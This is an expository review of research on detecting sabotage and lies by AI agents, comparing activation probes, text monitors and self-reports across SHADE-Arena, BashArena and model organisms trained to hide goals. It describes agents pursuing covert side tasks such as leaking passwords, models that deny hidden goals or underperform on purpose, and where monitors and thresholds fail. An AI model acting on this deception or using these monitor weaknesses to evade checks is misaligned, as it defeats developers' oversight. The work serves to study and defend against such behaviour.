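contrast = s(transcript with "No") − s(transcript with "Yes")

After sabotage, "No" is the lie, so the probe might score "No" at 0.7 and "Yes" at 0.2, for a contrast of 0.5. After honest work, it might score "No" at 0.2 and "Yes" at 0.7, for a contrast of −0.5. Some transcripts raise both scores, perhaps because they are about fraud or passwords, and the subtraction removes this shared increase.

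The probes read activations only at the added question and answer, so they depend on the agent's network to carry forward the relevant information from earlier steps. They also take somewhat more compute than a probe that uses activations the agent has already computed, because the agent has to process the question and both answers after every step. With two of the three model families, adding the question also removes the agent's earlier reasoning from the transcript, so its activations have to be computed again. This still takes far less compute than having a large language model reason about each step.

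Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs, all of which use six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the network:

- The linear ensemble has one linear probe for each layer. Each scores the last token of the answer, and the result is their average. For Qwen3.5-397B, one of the largest agents, it has 24,582 adjustable values.
- The second ensemble replaces each linear probe with a small network that has one hidden layer, which takes about 6.3 million values.
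- The covariance probe joins the activations of all six layers at each token and compresses them to 64 numbers. It uses the average of these numbers over the question and answer, and also how they vary together. It has about 3.2 million values.
- The axial probe is a small transformer with about 7.3 million values. It compares activations across tokens, then across layers, and repeats this four times.

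The covariance probe can detect patterns that an average would hide. If g_t is the compressed vector at token t and ḡ is its mean over n tokens, the covariance is

C = (1/n) Σ (g_t − ḡ)(g_t − ḡ)ᵀ

An entry of C is large and positive when two of the 64 numbers tend to rise and fall together from token to token. Two transcripts can have the same mean but quite different covariances.

On held-out FIBS transcripts, the linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925 on Qwen3.5-397B, while the covariance and axial probes both exceeded 0.99. The larger designs learned to detect this kind of lie better, but they did not always outperform the linear probes on agents.

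### Agents with a second task

The first test used SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios from 2025 in which an agent does a job for a user and sometimes also pursues a harmful side task. For instance, an agent asked to repay the user's friends might also be instructed to send money to someone else. In the original set-up, described in Anthropic's *SHADE-Arena*, a second model rated how suspicious the transcript was without being told about the side tasks. Scale AI's *SHADE-Arena* reports that human readers reached an AUROC of only 0.65, despite spending an average of 103 minutes on the transcripts.

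Hollinsworth and colleagues ran nine models as agents in 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios. Each agent worked through every scenario 25 times honestly and 25 times with a side task. They also ran the three largest agents, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, on 628 system administration and programming tasks from a second benchmark, BashArena. These agents did each task once honestly and once with each of four side tasks, such as leaking passwords. Honest work can look suspicious in BashArena because nearly all the tasks require the agent to change the firewall's list of permitted addresses.

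Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the steps by finding the first one in each bad run that pursued the side task. That step and all later ones counted as bad. Earlier steps counted as harmless, as did every step of an honest run. Recall in this experiment is therefore the share of bad steps that a monitor flags. A monitor that caught every saboteur with one well-timed alarm per bad run would still have low recall.

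The text monitors scored each step without seeing the agent's chain of thought or the system prompt, the opening instructions that described the side task. Kimi K3 monitored the other two large agents, and each of the three also monitored itself.

### The results

On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the covariance probe reached 0.980 on Qwen3.5-397B, and the best text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, reached 0.976.

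These differences are small, but the gap was much wider at a strict threshold with a 1% false-positive rate. There, the covariance probe flagged 73% of Qwen3.5-397B's bad steps on SHADE-Arena. Across the two benchmarks, the probe's recall on this agent was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3 as a monitor. Qwen3.5-397B, monitoring itself, did even worse than Kimi K3, with 30% recall on SHADE-Arena.

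The table gives results for BashArena, with recall at a 1% false-positive rate followed by AUROC.

| Agent | Agent monitoring itself | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Covariance probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42%, 0.957 | 35%, 0.976 | 73%, 0.980 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0%, 0.866 | 51%, 0.967 | 66%, 0.972 |
| Kimi K3 | 76%, 0.978 | 48%, 0.967 | 92%, 0.991 |

Nemotron-3 Ultra's recall of zero is partly a result of the 1% limit on false alarms. The model gave the maximum score of 100 to 1.03% of the harmless steps, so even the highest possible threshold would have exceeded the limit, and the researchers recorded no alarms. A slightly looser limit would have given it some recall. But its AUROC of 0.866, which doesn't depend on the limit, is easily the worst in the table.

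Self-monitoring was not always the weakest choice, since Kimi K3 judged its own work better than Claude Haiku 5.5 did on both measures. All the self-monitors read the transcript in a new conversation, which should have avoided most of the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found. But the results can't separate any remaining leniency from lack of skill. Kimi K3 also monitored other agents, but they behaved differently, so a difference in its recall would not show that it favoured itself.

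Text monitors beat the best probe in some tests. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena runs, GPT-6.1 Sol was ahead, though by less than a percentage point at the 1% false-positive setting. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the text monitors overtook the best probe at the 5% setting, where Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 88.9% of the bad steps, GPT-6.1 Sol 84.8%, and the best probe 78.9%.

No single probe design was best for every agent. At the 1% setting on SHADE-Arena, the linear ensemble flagged 45.6% of Nemotron-3 Ultra's bad steps, while the covariance probe flagged only 29.1%. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble did far worse than the covariance probe. A developer has to choose a design before knowing which will work, so reporting the best of four for each agent somewhat overstates how well probes perform. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the covariance or axial probe, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra, a developer who followed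 that advice would have flagged about a third fewer bad steps than with the linear ensemble.

### More data and larger agents

The researchers trained each probe on between 3,000 and about 153,000 transcripts to test the effect of dataset size. AUROC on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the largest size. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set improved the average AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and large agent, and in nine of them the gain was clearly more than chance. Most gains were small, such as 0.010 for the axial probe on Qwen3.5-397B. The largest was 0.175, for the ensemble of small networks on Kimi K3.

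The variety of examples made little difference. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This is encouraging for developers who can produce only a few kinds of example, although all the families here are about falsehoods and may be less varied than they look.

Probes also worked better on larger agents, up to a point. On Qwen3.5-2B, the best probe flagged 14% of bad steps at a 1% false-positive rate. It flagged 75% on the 27-billion-parameter version and did no better on the two larger ones (75% and 73%). For the three Nemotron-3 models, the figure rose with size from 23% to 39% and then 46%. The largest of these has 550 billion parameters, yet its sabotage was much harder to detect than that of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Model family evidently matters as well as size, so a probe's recall on one company's model may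 not carry over to another's.

The results on small models were probably poor partly because these models track less information. Their probes were also much more sensitive to the wording of the question. Changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

### Was the comparison fair?

The probes had information that the text monitors lacked, because the system prompt describing the agent's side task was still in its context when it processed the added question. A probe could in principle have scored well just by detecting that prompt.

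The results imply that the covariance probe picked up something about whether the agent had begun to act on the side-task prompt. Of the 16,896 harmless steps in Qwen3.5-397B's SHADE-Arena runs, 5,875 came from runs with a side task, before the agent had started on it. A probe that detected only the prompt would give these steps the same score as the bad ones, so its AUROC would be about 0.83 and it would catch none of the bad steps at a 1% false-positive rate. But knowing the side task makes it much easier to tell which actions serve it, and the text monitors had to guess what it was. An agent that misbehaved on its own initiative would have no side-task prompt, so a probe would depend on how the agent represented its own aims.

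The text monitors also couldn't read the agents' chain of thought, which is a serious handicap with current agents. In one example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, the agent names the side task in its reasoning and weighs ways to carry it out discreetly, which any competent monitor would notice. The results therefore apply to developers who can't see their agents' reasoning or don't trust it, and don't show that a probe would beat a text monitor that can also read the reasoning.

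On BashArena, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra often mentioned the side task in messages or commands that the text monitors could see, which helped those monitors. A search for telltale phrases found at least one in 20% to 67% of these agents' runs, depending on the side task, but in less than 4% of Kimi K3's. The covariance probe had its highest BashArena recall on Kimi K3, so it does not seem to have relied on such mentions.

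The commercial monitors did not get a proper test. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 3,434 of the 21,720 steps in Qwen3.5-397B's SHADE-Arena runs, including about half of the bad steps, mostly because Anthropic's safety filters block material about cyberattacks. The researchers gave each refusal the highest possible suspicion score, which was reasonable because refusals were much more common on bad steps. But Claude Opus 5.5 also refused about 5% of the harmless steps, so it could not meet a 1% limit on false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same problem on BashArena, where 5% to 12% of harmless steps either received a score of 100 or were blocked by its provider's filter. It also ran at a low reasoning setting. A company that monitors its own agents with its own model could presumably switch such filters off, and might well get better results.

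The researchers set every threshold on the test data. For each monitor, they found the score that at most 1% of the harmless steps reached, then measured recall on the same runs. A developer has to set the threshold beforehand, without knowing whether it will hold. In one of Gao's tests, a probe threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% on new tasks. Setting thresholds on the test data makes all the monitors look better, so it may not change their ranking much. But it would favour any monitor whose scores shift a lot between tasks, and we can't tell from the experiment which monitors those are.

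The choice of question had a larger effect on the comparison. The researchers tried three questions on the same runs and, for BashArena, chose the most specific, which asks whether the agent took actions towards a hidden side task. On Qwen3.5-397B, this raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over the question used for SHADE-Arena. The probe's lead over Claude Haiku 5.5 on that agent was only 0.004, so with the SHADE-Arena question the probe would probably have come second. The question mattered less on Kimi K3, where the covariance and axial probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99 with all three.

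Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high in practice, because it applies to each step. Qwen3.5-397B's honest runs averaged about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If false alarms were independent, 27% of honest runs on SHADE-Arena and 54% on BashArena would contain at least one false alarm. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower these figures, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also say that false positives may be a problem in use.

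The test also leaves out some of the sabotage that is hardest to spot. The researchers excluded 12 of SHADE-Arena's 26 scenarios because they could not easily label the bad steps one at a time. They also dropped any run with a side task in which the labelling model, Claude Haiku 5.5, found no bad step. In a scenario about dividing money between charities, Kimi K3 completed the side task in 24 of 25 runs, but the labelling model identified a first bad step in only four. Sabotage that consists of many slightly skewed decisions is therefore largely missing. The labels that remain seem fairly reliable. After showing the labelling model the agent's reasoning as well, the researchers estimated that it would have kept 97% of its SHADE-Arena labels and nearly all of its BashArena ones.

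### Obedient saboteurs and honest monitors

The agents misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The system prompt described the agent as a security tester helping to check safety systems, so the agent may have regarded the side task as legitimate work for its developer, even though the user didn't know about it. "No" was still a false answer to the question about the user's wishes, and the probes could detect that. A model with a harmful goal of its own might represent its actions differently.

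There is some evidence that it matters whether a model was prompted or trained to misbehave. In *Did You Lie*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. On 31 models prompted to lie, all four generally did better the more capable the model was. On 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie, the probes did much worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did better on some models of this kind in tests of hidden beliefs, but these tests were separate from their agent experiments, which involved only instructed misbehaviour.

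The monitors had no motive to collude. When a copy of the agent served as its monitor, the copy received a different prompt, had no information about the side task and gained nothing from its success. Its recall therefore measures its skill and any bias towards its own work. In terms of the break-even calculation, the experiment estimates r_m, the recall of an honest text monitor, but not q, the chance that the monitor withholds an alarm. Text monitors also face threats other than collusion. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the red-team exercise that informed METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that models can subvert the language models that monitor them.

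At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe flagged more bad steps than the self-monitor for all three large agents on both benchmarks. If these results hold, q hardly matters to a developer choosing between a probe and a copy of the agent. It would matter if a copy that could read the agent's chain of thought caught more bad steps than the probe, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test this.

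## Lies that the transcript does not reveal

An agent that leaks passwords has to run a command to do it, which a good enough reader could notice, but some lies leave no evidence in the transcript. Suppose a developer asks two models whether they secretly steer customers towards one supplier. One was trained to do this and the other has no such goal, but both give the same reply, that their advice is objective. Even an honest and very capable text monitor can't tell from the transcript which model is lying. A probe might be able to, because the two models' activations can differ.

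Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the transcript shows that the model knew it was false, as with the blender that the assistant claimed was in stock. They call a knowing falsehood introspective if a reader would need more information about the model to recognise it as one. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the same label is correct for any competent model. The FIBS training data consists of contextual falsehoods and false statements about well-known facts, so it was unclear whether the resulting probes would also detect introspective falsehoods.

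### What does the model believe?

To score a detector on introspective falsehoods, researchers have to establish what the model believed. They can ask it a question without pressure, check that it always gives the same answer, and then add something that makes it answer differently. Or they can train a belief into the model and check that it acts on that belief.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain how both methods can mislead. Pressure can change what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to make it stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was not a lie. Training can also produce a reflex, so a model trained to give wrong answers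 to anyone called Alice may do so without aiming to mislead her.

Researchers can identify some of these lies from the chain of thought, because a model sometimes writes there that it is about to lie. But a test that includes only such lies can't show whether a detector works on lies that the model never mentions in its reasoning. Most of the evidence on hidden goals has this limitation, because researchers usually select the lies by reading the model's reasoning.

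### Hints and censored answers

In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a line saying that the answer key marked one option as correct. If the model switched to that option and argued for it without mentioning the key, they counted the answer as a lie. If the key agreed with the model's original answer, they counted the answer as honest. They then removed the model's reasoning, asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and scored the prewritten answers "Yes" and "No" as in the agent experiments.

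The small transformer probe separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly on most of the larger models. The researchers had set its threshold in advance to give 5% false positives on honest FIBS examples. At this threshold, it flagged between 53% and 97% of the lies on the larger models and between 0% and 7% of the honest answers. The linear ensemble never flagged more than 42% of the lies. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the transformer and covariance probes flagged too many honest answers to be useful at the preset threshold, at least 20% and in some cases nearly all of them.

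In this test, a text monitor can guess that the model followed the key if the key gives D, the model answers D, and the monitor can identify C as the correct answer.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions, such as why Hong Kong's 2019 district council elections mattered. Models developed in China sometimes answer these truthfully and sometimes repeat the government's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how false each answer was from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10. On these clear cases, all four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. At a preset threshold on Kimi K3, the covariance and transformer probes flagged every deceptive answer and no honest ones, while the linear ensemble flagged only 17% of the deceptive answers.

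These results probably overstate how well the probes work. The researchers discarded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers as neither clearly false nor clearly truthful. The honest answers came from between two and 22 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could have scored well partly by telling topics apart. The ratings also show only that an answer was false, not that the model knew it was false.

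Claude Haiku 4.5 is itself a text monitor, and it could recognise the false answers because it doesn't share the censorship. Only a monitor with the same censorship or the same instructions as the watched model can't detect these lies. A developer whose only capable monitor is a copy of that model would therefore miss them.

### Models that deny a hidden goal

The test closest to the example of the two suppliers used eight model organisms, versions of Qwen3.6-27B that each have a hidden goal or habit and deny it when asked. UK AISI had trained seven of them for *Did You Lie*, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth. The researchers asked each organism about its own goal, where a denial is a lie, and about the other organisms' goals, where a denial is honest. They kept only lies in which the model's reasoning mentioned the goal, then removed the reasoning and asked whether the model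 had responded truthfully.

They trained a separate transformer probe on each organism's activations, using the FIBS examples. The table compares the probes' recall at a 2% false-positive rate with that of a self-report score, which measures how strongly the organism leans towards "No" when asked whether it was truthful.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe: AUROC | Self-report: AUROC | Probe: recall | Self-report: recall |
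|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider to some customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
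| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, even though it was trained on very different lies, but the median recall was only 40%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal and asks about it once. With 40% recall and 2% false positives, an alarm raises that chance to about 69%, while the lack of one lowers it only to about 6%.

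A probe's reading can depend heavily on the setting, as it did for the organism that promotes a cloud provider. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, this model recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, in almost every answer about renting graphics processors. It never does so when the prompt describes a free-tier user. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users.

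In one sense the probe was right both times, because the model doesn't pursue the goal with a free user and its denial there may be sincere. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe this as a persona that does not believe it has the goal. But a developer who questioned the model only as a free user would get almost no alarms, even though the same model reliably misleads paying customers. To find the goal, the developer would first have to put the model in a setting where it pursues that goal, and might not know what that setting is.

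When the user was on the free tier, the probe also ranked denials about Bird Labs above denials of other goals 75% of the time. If all of these denials were sincere, that figure should be close to 50%. The probe may therefore react partly to topics the model was trained to issue denials about, whether or not it is lying. This could also inflate the scores for the other organisms, since each lie in the test concerns the organism's own topic and each honest answer concerns a different one.

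The maths organism is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect it does not fully believe it has the goal when someone only asks about it. In its reasoning, it tends to mention being trained to underperform, whereas other organisms write that they know or do something. An activation oracle also did worst on this organism. When the researchers put one of its deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

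Their explanation is plausible, but it may be circular. If a probe's failure counts as evidence that the model had no belief to detect, no result could count against the probe. The improvement after the wrong answer is better evidence, although a visible wrong answer also gives the probe more information.

### The model's own yes-or-no preference

The self-report score requires no probe. The developer asks the model whether it responded truthfully and computes

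score = ln p(No) − ln p(Yes)

from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. The model can lie and still have a revealing score. If it assigns 98% to "Yes" and 2% to "No" after a lie, the score is about −3.9. If it assigns 99.9% and 0.1% after an honest answer, the score is about −6.9. It would almost always answer "Yes" in both cases, but the lie gets the higher score.

Across the eight organisms, self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. Median recall was 39% for self-report and 40% for the probe. Self-report was also nearly perfect for most of the larger models on the questions with a hint. The model's output probabilities therefore contain much of the information that the transcript lacks, and a developer may not need to look at the activations.

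Probes still have some advantages over self-report. In the agent experiments, the best probe flagged more bad steps than self-report for all three large agents. Training can also directly shape the output that self-report relies on. Rewarding a model for confidently insisting on its honesty lowers the self-report score, whereas FAR.AI expects ordinary training to put much less pressure on internal representations. The self-report signal survived in the organisms, which had been trained to deny their goals, but nobody had trained them against this score.

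Some models also describe themselves inaccurately. *Did You Lie* reports that Llama-3.3-70B, without any special training, wrongly answered "yes" to four of 22 questions about its goals and training, including whether it had a hidden objective. When asked about four of the organisms' behaviours, it falsely said it had them between 17.5% and 20% of the time. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

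The activation oracle had a median AUROC of 0.94, slightly higher than either method's, and did much better than the probe on the two organisms that assume the user's gender. But it takes far more compute to run and, unlike a probe, may be vulnerable to collusion.

### A less encouraging study

Cooney, Africa and Irving of UK AISI had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Did You Lie*, published in June 2026. They first tested 31 models of 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters on trivia questions that the models answered correctly when nothing pushed them to lie. System prompts then gave the models reasons to be honest or to lie, such as direct instructions, pressure or a role to play.

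To study lies instilled by training, the researchers used 13 model organisms of seven types, built on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. They had examined seven earlier families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For their own organisms, they required the belief to appear in the chain of thought, and for some they also tested whether it affected other tasks. For example, one organism trained to believe that the user was a woman denied knowing the user's gender, but translated "I went" into French with the feminine form "allée".

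The table gives median results for two probes and a classifier that uses only the model's output probabilities. One probe averages its scores over the tokens of the reply. The other, called Did-You-Lie, reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" after the model is asked whether it has just lied. The classifier uses patterns in how the model answers 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
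|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers also put the gender secret in an ordinary model's system prompt instead of training it in. The Did-You-Lie probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the drop with the trained-in secret probably came from the training. The probe on the reply was at chance even with the prompted secret, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie at all.

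A text monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It could read the chain of thought, and the researchers had kept only lies in which the chain of thought clearly showed the model's belief. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a model that kept such beliefs out of its chain of thought, which is where a probe would be most useful.

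### Why did the two studies get such different results?

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, and UK AISI set its thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. Questions about a model's secrets are unlike ordinary instructions, so scores can shift and leave the threshold too high or too low. A probe that flagged 4% of lies and no honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it scored every lie above every honest answer. The AUROC of 0.75 shows that both probes' scores still contained useful information that was lost when the thresholds were applied.

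The measure can't fully explain the gap between the two probes. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their transformer probe on the seven shared types of organism, with honest answers to control questions for comparison, its median AUROC was 0.94. The Did-You-Lie probe's median was 0.75. Training on the organism's own activations doesn't explain the gap either, because both teams trained a separate probe for each organism.

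The probe's design seems to matter most. The Did-You-Lie probe reads one layer at one token, while the transformer combines six layers and many tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained single-layer, single-token linear probes on the same FIBS data as the transformer. These probes' median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86 for the four deeper layers. The simpler design would therefore account for between about half and all of the gap, depending on which of those layers the developer picked. This is a problem for the argument about collusion, which is clearest for the simplest probes.

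The training data may explain some of the rest. UK AISI trained the Did-You-Lie probe on each organism's answers about which country a famous city is in, when it was instructed to be honest or to lie. FIBS covers many more kinds of falsehood. The two teams also asked different questions. UK AISI averaged its results over two base models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. They have not separated these effects.

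The AUROC of 0.94 also came from transcripts that still contained the model's reasoning, which mentioned the hidden goal. On the maths organism, the newer probe scored about 0.04 lower than the Did-You-Lie probe.

UK AISI distinguishes between using a lie detector as one piece of evidence among many in an audit and using it to support a firm claim, such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. The newer results make the first use more credible, but they are far from supporting the second, because median recall is 40% and one probe flags almost nothing when the wrong persona is active.

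### When every reply is the same

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their introspective tests as cases where text monitors cannot work. EleutherAI, a research group, published an experiment in August 2026 that casts doubt on this. Its members had noticed that text monitors did surprisingly well while they were competing in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest.

Researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each. They kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired each with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. For the 60 questions that Gemma could answer, this reply would be a lie. Because the reply was identical in all 120 conversations, its wording could not help a judge tell the lies from the honest replies.

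Three judges from different model families still achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. EleutherAI attributes this to the judges using their own knowledge as a guide to what the other model knows. If a judge finds a question easy, a similarly trained model probably knows the answer too, so "I don't know" is suspicious.

Several checks support this. EleutherAI removed the reply and asked one of the judges, Qwen 3.5 9B, whether it knew the answer. Its response predicted the lies about as well as its verdicts had. Whether it could actually answer the question predicted them better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where the judge's knowledge was the same, its verdicts were no better than chance. The two models' knowledge also overlapped heavily. When one did not know an answer, the other did not know it either about 96% of the time, compared with an overall rate of about 23%.

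The experiment is narrow. The researchers wrote the reply themselves, so Gemma never decided to lie. They also excluded questions that Gemma answered correctly only some of the time, which would be harder to judge. The method also depends on a fact that both models could have learned from similar text. If a developer had removed that fact from Gemma through further training, an honest "I don't know" would look like a lie.

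A classifier with no factual knowledge can detect a lie from the wording of a reply. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small classifiers on replies from four models, some of which had been instructed to deceive. Using only the words of the question and the reply, without the instruction, the classifiers reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding the activations from a single layer raised the average to 0.98. These figures are the best of 64 runs, so they are somewhat optimistic, but they suggest that activations add to a signal that is often already present in the text.

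A judge from another company can work out from its own knowledge that most models know the capital of Honduras, but not that a particular model has a hidden goal of promoting Bird Labs. It would need other evidence for that. The Bird Labs organism recommended the company in response to 158 of 159 test questions from enterprise customers, so a text monitor that compared many of its conversations would have a good chance of noticing the pattern, even if a single transcript didn't reveal the lie.

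Researchers are also trying to read concealed knowledge directly from a model's internals. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a test that looks for signs that a suspect recognises a particular item, without needing a confession. The adapted test recovered answers from models trained to hide what they knew, and distinguished hidden knowledge from knowledge that developers had removed. It added most to behavioural evidence when a model concealed something confidently. But it failed on a model trained specifically to disguise its recognition, much as a probe can become unreliable when a model is trained against it.

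### The advantage of a similar judge

If a judge relies on its own knowledge, the best judge of what a model knows should be one with very similar knowledge, ideally a copy. EleutherAI found some support for this in Qwen 3.5 27B, which judged its own conversations very well when the prompt presented them as another model's. The approach did not generalize to the Gemma and Nemotron models.

A copy's advantage probably comes more from shared knowledge than from special insight into itself. *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models could predict their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their later behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted those models' behaviour from the same records. The models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's.

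A copy of the monitored model is useful as a monitor because it shares the model's knowledge, but it is hard to trust because it may also share a hidden goal. In the Bird Labs example, a copy might be the only text monitor that could recognise the lie from a single denial, but its training would have taught it to keep the goal secret.

An earlier version of the watched model, from before the training that might have instilled a goal, could be a reasonable compromise as a monitor. It would share most of the watched model's knowledge of the world and have had less opportunity to acquire the same goal. None of these experiments tested such a monitor. It would also have no information about a goal that arose later, so a developer would still want a probe on the newer model's activations.

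## How probes fail on unfamiliar data

A probe can miss bad actions even when nothing is trying to fool it. It learns to separate two sets of training examples, and real transcripts may resemble neither. Early results suggested this was a minor problem. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, a probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies. The researchers still thought this was not good enough for a robust defence.

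UK AISI repeated the work for *Did You Lie* and could reproduce the published performance only by copying a step in the released code that didn't match the described method. After they corrected the step, recall on the role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The probe averages its token scores into one score per reply, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the harmless replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded, which gives long replies more weight. Suppose 95 harmless replies have 500 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and five have 10 tokens each, all scoring 3. The short replies supply only about 0.1% of the tokens, so the pooled threshold is below 1. All five then set off false alarms, and the false-positive rate is at least 5% instead of 1%. The cause in the real data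 may be different, but the drop in recall means that the correct threshold was higher than the one in the code.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

A correctly set threshold can still fail on a different kind of text. Suppose the scores of harmless chat replies follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of lies have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless replies and 75% of the lies. A developer then uses the probe on coding agents, and something about their transcripts, perhaps the large amount of code, lowers every score by 2. The same threshold now catches only 9% of the lies. If the new text raised every score by 2 instead, the threshold would catch nearly all the lies but also flag 37% of the harmless replies. The AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't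 change their ranking.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies by four open-weight models. In one part of the collection, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it did know. A probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B usually scored these lies higher than honest replies. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the lies.

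Developers can often fix this kind of failure by resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new setting, which are easy to collect. How much that helps depends on how well the probe separates the highest-scoring harmless cases from the lies. Al Zami and colleagues also set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

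Recall can also change sharply near a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect misleading reports by agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. Their probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. Of 37 runs containing such claims, it caught seven at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. A small error in calibrating the threshold could therefore change recall a great deal. However, this was not a clean test of unfamiliar data, and the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts.

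### A competition to detect lies

A new threshold can't help if the probe ranks the cases badly. Probes often did so in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the July contest that EleutherAI had entered. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for models from three families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super. On the text-only track, detectors could read the conversations, question the watched model and use a small trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. On the white-box track, they could also use activations and output probabilities. The contest scored entries for its leaderboards on two hidden datasets, Iris and Notus.

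EleutherAI published its own results alongside those of the organisers' baselines. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline text judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Best baseline probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

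The baseline probe's scores on Iris varied widely around their average, from 0.950 on Qwen to 0.475 on Nemotron. Its threshold also failed. On Qwen, the probe ranked the replies well, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.635. The baseline judge had the same problem to a lesser degree, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.821 on Iris.

EleutherAI's text method broke the judge's work into small steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the watched model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out the hedging and style. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the options reversed the second time.

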